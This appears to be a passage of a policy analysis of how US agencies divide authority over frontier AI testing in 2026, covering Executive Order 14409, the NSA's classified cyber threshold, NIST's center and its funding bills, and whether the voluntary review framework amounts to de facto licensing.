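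One answer is to accredit the evaluator's competence instead of a fixed list of tests. Accreditors already do this for some laboratories under a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory add or change methods within its field if it first shows that each new method works and keeps records that the accreditor can inspect. An AI evaluator with a flexible scope could replace a saturated benchmark in a week without prior approval. Any approved list of tests could also have an expiry date.

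This works for benchmarks, where an evaluator can show that a new test is suitably difficult and correctly scored, but not for loss of control, where an evaluator cannot show that a new method works because nobody knows what a correct result looks like. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said of METR's work at Anthropic that expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access.

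Accreditation should therefore probably start with what an accreditor can check, namely conflicts of interest, security, record-keeping and the running of benchmarks. The accreditor should state that the accreditation covers only these areas. Otherwise a developer could advertise that an "accredited evaluator" had examined its model, and many customers would assume the model was safe.

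## How authority is divided among agencies

An evaluator, accredited or not, can measure how good a model is at hacking, but someone else has to set the acceptable limit and decide what should happen to a model that exceeds it. No single agency does all of this for AI the way NHTSA does for cars. President Trump divided some of the work among several agencies in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026.

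### Four separate powers

Control over a risky model involves four powers, and an institution can hold one without the others.

- Defining a method means deciding what a test contains and how to score it.
- Running a test takes staff, computers and access to the model.
- Setting a threshold means choosing the result at which a model needs special treatment.
- Acting on the result means delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model, or making the developer fix it.

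| Power | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons | Everyday harms, such as bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a method | Treasury, the NSA and CISA for the classified test; NIST's center for unclassified ones | NIST's center, with the Energy laboratories and other agencies | NIST, standards committees and the regulators of each sector |
| Run a test | Probably the NSA for the classified test; NIST's center; developers | NIST's center and its partner agencies; developers | Mostly developers and the organisations that use the system |
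| Set a threshold | The NSA's director | Developers, for their own models | Regulators in some sectors; elsewhere, whoever uses the system |
| Act on the result | Developers; the Commerce Department, through export controls | The same, in principle | Regulators such as NHTSA and the FDA; courts |

The order's classified test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would not become a "covered frontier model" unless it was also good at hacking. NIST's center could still test it with the other agencies in the TRAINS task force, which the newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes as designed for rapid response. But the order doesn't assign anyone to decide how much chemical or biological uplift is too much.

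Who has authority over everyday harms from AI depends on the industry. The FDA can act against a hospital's triage software if the software counts as a medical device. An appliance chain that uses an AI agent to handle refunds mostly decides for itself how many mistakes the agent may make, as long as the chain obeys consumer law.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order followed a dispute within the government. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and NIST's center soon had access to the model but CISA did not. By May the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

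Section 3 of the signed order settles much of this in the security agencies' favour. According to the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. The order gave the three lead agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

1. Create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
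2. Design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The Treasury may have been chosen because another section of the order puts it in charge of a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. It also already works with banks, and the order names community banks among the organisations that need help.

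NIST has a smaller role than it appears to. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. NIST is not among those consulted. It might have had even less influence under the rejected draft from May, which left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. The draft also allowed the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

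The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on May 1 and to the public on June 15, the government could have it from April 1, 75 days before the public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage lasts, so "a 30-day review" can understate the total wait.

A developer can decline to take part, but the NSA can still label its model. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA decides through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". That is true, though the NSA cannot easily test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over. The label imposes no duty under the order, and section 3 disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models.

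In August the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). This excludes a large group of models for which testing before release matters most, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Export controls and an unpublished framework

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical information can be sent abroad or shared with foreign nationals. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for all users, perhaps because an online service cannot easily check its users' citizenship. In PBS's *Anthropic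 disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar called the action the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off models on the grounds that they were unsafe for the public.

The department, which is only consulted under section 3, had therefore used a stronger power than any in the order. That power came from export law, which NIST does not administer. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, so one agency's action interrupted another's work. The administration lifted the restrictions on July 1.

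On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to release key documents despite an agreement with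 the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security tests of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. His remark is good evidence that the NSA wants more access, but not that the framework was working.

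### Whether the center stopped publishing

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told NIST's center, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its findings. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was to keep testing models internally. On November 8 ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) story saying the center "has stopped publishing its research".

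The center's output after June does not fit that sentence.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Results for a Chinese model |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | Results for a Chinese model |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Results for a Chinese model |
| October | Ten practices for incidents, from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Advice |
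| November 24 | Draft guideline on uplift studies | Advice |

The last two documents are easy to reconcile with AP's story, although the uplift draft came out 16 days after it. Both explain how to do something without reporting how any model performed, so a halt to findings would not cover them.

The three assessments are harder to explain. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the halt as covering public reports on the capabilities of leading models. Officials may have meant only American models, or they may have relaxed the instruction after a few weeks. Either way, AP's sentence is too broad. It would be more accurate to say that the center publishes guidelines and assessments of Chinese models, but not its findings on the leading American ones. The center had published no comparable report on an American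 model since 2024, so the halt may have changed little that the public could see, though it did make such a report less likely in future.

AP dates Congress's questions to August, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already written to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 30. Budd argues that the center's published work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 17 days after he wrote, though the timing may be a coincidence.

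### Who the center answers to

The center has no legal independence, although AP calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. It is part of NIST, whose head reports to the commerce secretary. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since also been the center's acting director.

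Control has been moving towards the White House since about the same time. According to Reuters, The Information reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months before October. Under the October plan, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

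These accounts come from different anonymous sources and agree on the direction of the change, so the basic story is probably right, though the formal position remains unclear. An informal reporting line can be as powerful as an official one, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out who approved a decision.

Critics told AP that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others said that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both are possible, but Cairncross's role is the clearest reason for concern. He helped stop the reports, is one of the officials the NSA consults on designations, and would supervise some of the center's leaders. If the center found a fault in the government's test, it would have to report it to someone with an interest in that test.

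### The center's money and the bills to make it permanent

If each expert cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the center's $10 million a year would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers. AP reports that the center has lost staff, which is unsurprising because AI companies pay much more. Kratsios has told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

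No statute requires the center to exist, so a commerce secretary could close it. Several proposals in 2026 would change this.

| Proposal | Progress | Money for the center |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, from Senators Young and Cantwell | Reintroduced in February | Not given in the announcement |
| Great American AI Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte | Draft issued in June | $100 million a year |
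| AI Security and Innovation Act, from Representative Obernolte | Passed the House science committee unanimously in June | $20 million a year |

The Senate bill would authorise the center to promote voluntary standards and work with the national laboratories to create places to test AI (Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026)). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives the funding figure for the House draft. That draft will be harder to pass because it would also override state AI laws for three years (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)).

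Obernolte's narrower bill got furthest. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he called its $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also favoured a larger amount.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the center a secure legal basis but few powers.

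- The director could evaluate American and foreign models, in classified and unclassified tests, under voluntary agreements. The tests could cover cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.
- The director could publish the evaluations, but would need a company's consent to release information it had supplied.
- No government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.
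- The center would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the law would expire after five years.
- The commerce secretary could hire at most 15 experts under the bill's special pay rules.

The publication clause would have helped in June, because it lets the director decide whether to publish. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill does not protect the director from dismissal, so an official who wanted to stop a report could still threaten to fire the director.

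The bill could also cause some confusion, because it would require the center to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" within 180 days, while the NSA applies a secret definition of a "covered frontier model". A product could meet one definition and not the other. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

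### Whether security agencies or a measurement laboratory should lead

The case for the NSA rests mostly on its knowledge of how real attackers work and which American networks are weak, much of which is secret. A laboratory limited to unclassified tests might spend months measuring a skill that attackers no longer need. Secrecy also helps keep test material out of models' training data. Even Budd, who wanted the center to keep publishing, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise".

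The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency has been using a version of Mythos to check military defences and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Under a national security directive from June, defence and intelligence agencies must also get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA therefore has a use for the same ability it is supposed to treat as a danger. Its measurements may still be accurate, but the conflict might affect which flaws it tells developers to fix.

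The other objection is that nobody outside can check the test. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no one is in a position to catch an error. The order is ambiguous about whether the director sets the threshold. It directs the three lead agencies to "determine the threshold", then has the NSA's director make "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold or applying it. On either reading, the director decides which models are covered.

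An error in the classified test could easily be an ordinary statistical one. Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60 successes. A model that would succeed at 57% of all similar tasks should fall below the threshold. But with a sample of 100, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43/100), or about 5 points, so the model would score 60 or more about three times in ten. An outside statistician could spot this at once and suggest more tasks or a margin for error, but the public has no way of knowing whether anyone has done so.

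A measurement laboratory such as NIST is better suited to this part of the work. NIST publishes its methods, invites criticism and has written guidance on this kind of uncertainty. Its center already had agreements with the main developers, and according to Gizmodo, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. But the center has a small budget and no permanent director, and it now reports partly through the White House, so putting it in charge today would not guarantee independence.

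Liu proposes a compromise in which federally funded research centers would assess the evaluations and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centers could include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and those run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers have secure buildings, suitable staff and no financial dependence on AI developers. However, they rely on the government for money, and the Defense Department would choose them under the proposal. Since the NSA is part of that department, the centers might hesitate to criticise the NSA's test.

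Dividing the work by what has to be secret would be better still. The tasks have to be secret, and perhaps the exact threshold does too. The scoring rule, the number of tasks, the margin of error and the process for disputing a result mostly do not, so NIST could set and publish them while the NSA writes and runs the tasks. NIST already runs its AI Technology Evaluation in a similar way, with secret data and public scores. The Energy laboratories and health agencies know more than the NSA about chemical and biological risks, so there is little reason for the NSA to lead in those areas.

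### Whether the voluntary framework is licensing in practice

On paper, the executive order sets up voluntary review of AI models rather than a licensing system. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that this is the most an administration can do without Congress, because existing national security laws give the president no obvious basis for making companies submit their models.

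Critics reply that what matters is what happens to a company that displeases the government. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the later go-ahead together "amount to" licensing, though none would by itself. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Because the two groups have such different politics, the criticism is harder to dismiss as partisan.

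The threat can work even if developers are not certain it will be carried out. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $100 million and a forced withdrawal would cost it $1 billion. Taking part makes financial sense if refusing would raise the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than ten percentage points. After June 12, a developer could reasonably have feared an increase that large.

The timing weakens this argument somewhat. The White House did not finish the framework until August, so neither event in June shows how it works. Anthropic had let the NSA and NIST's center use Mythos Preview in April, which made it an unlikely target for punishment over refusing tests. It was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced the export controls. The administration may have had a real security concern, a grudge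 or both. If cooperation did not protect Anthropic, other developers have less reason to expect joining the framework to protect them.

It helps to compare the arrangement with an ordinary licence, such as one to fly a plane.

| Feature | Pilot's licence | AI developers since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to get permission first | Yes | No |
| Published criteria | Yes | No |
| Power to stop the activity | Yes | Yes, as the export controls showed |
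| Established way to appeal | Yes | None in the order, which creates no right that anyone can enforce in court |

"Licensing" therefore misdescribes the law, but the critics are right that officials influenced when two companies could release their models. The result lacks the protections that a licensing system gives applicants. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version of one" because the government acted after the release and without clear rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Publishing the framework would answer some of these complaints, since developers could see what officials expect of them.

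Only Congress can fully settle who may act on a bad result. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power of this kind, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Those conditions would slow the government down, so a law might let it act immediately for a few days and require a judge's approval to continue. A developer would then know which official had stopped its model and where to challenge the decision.
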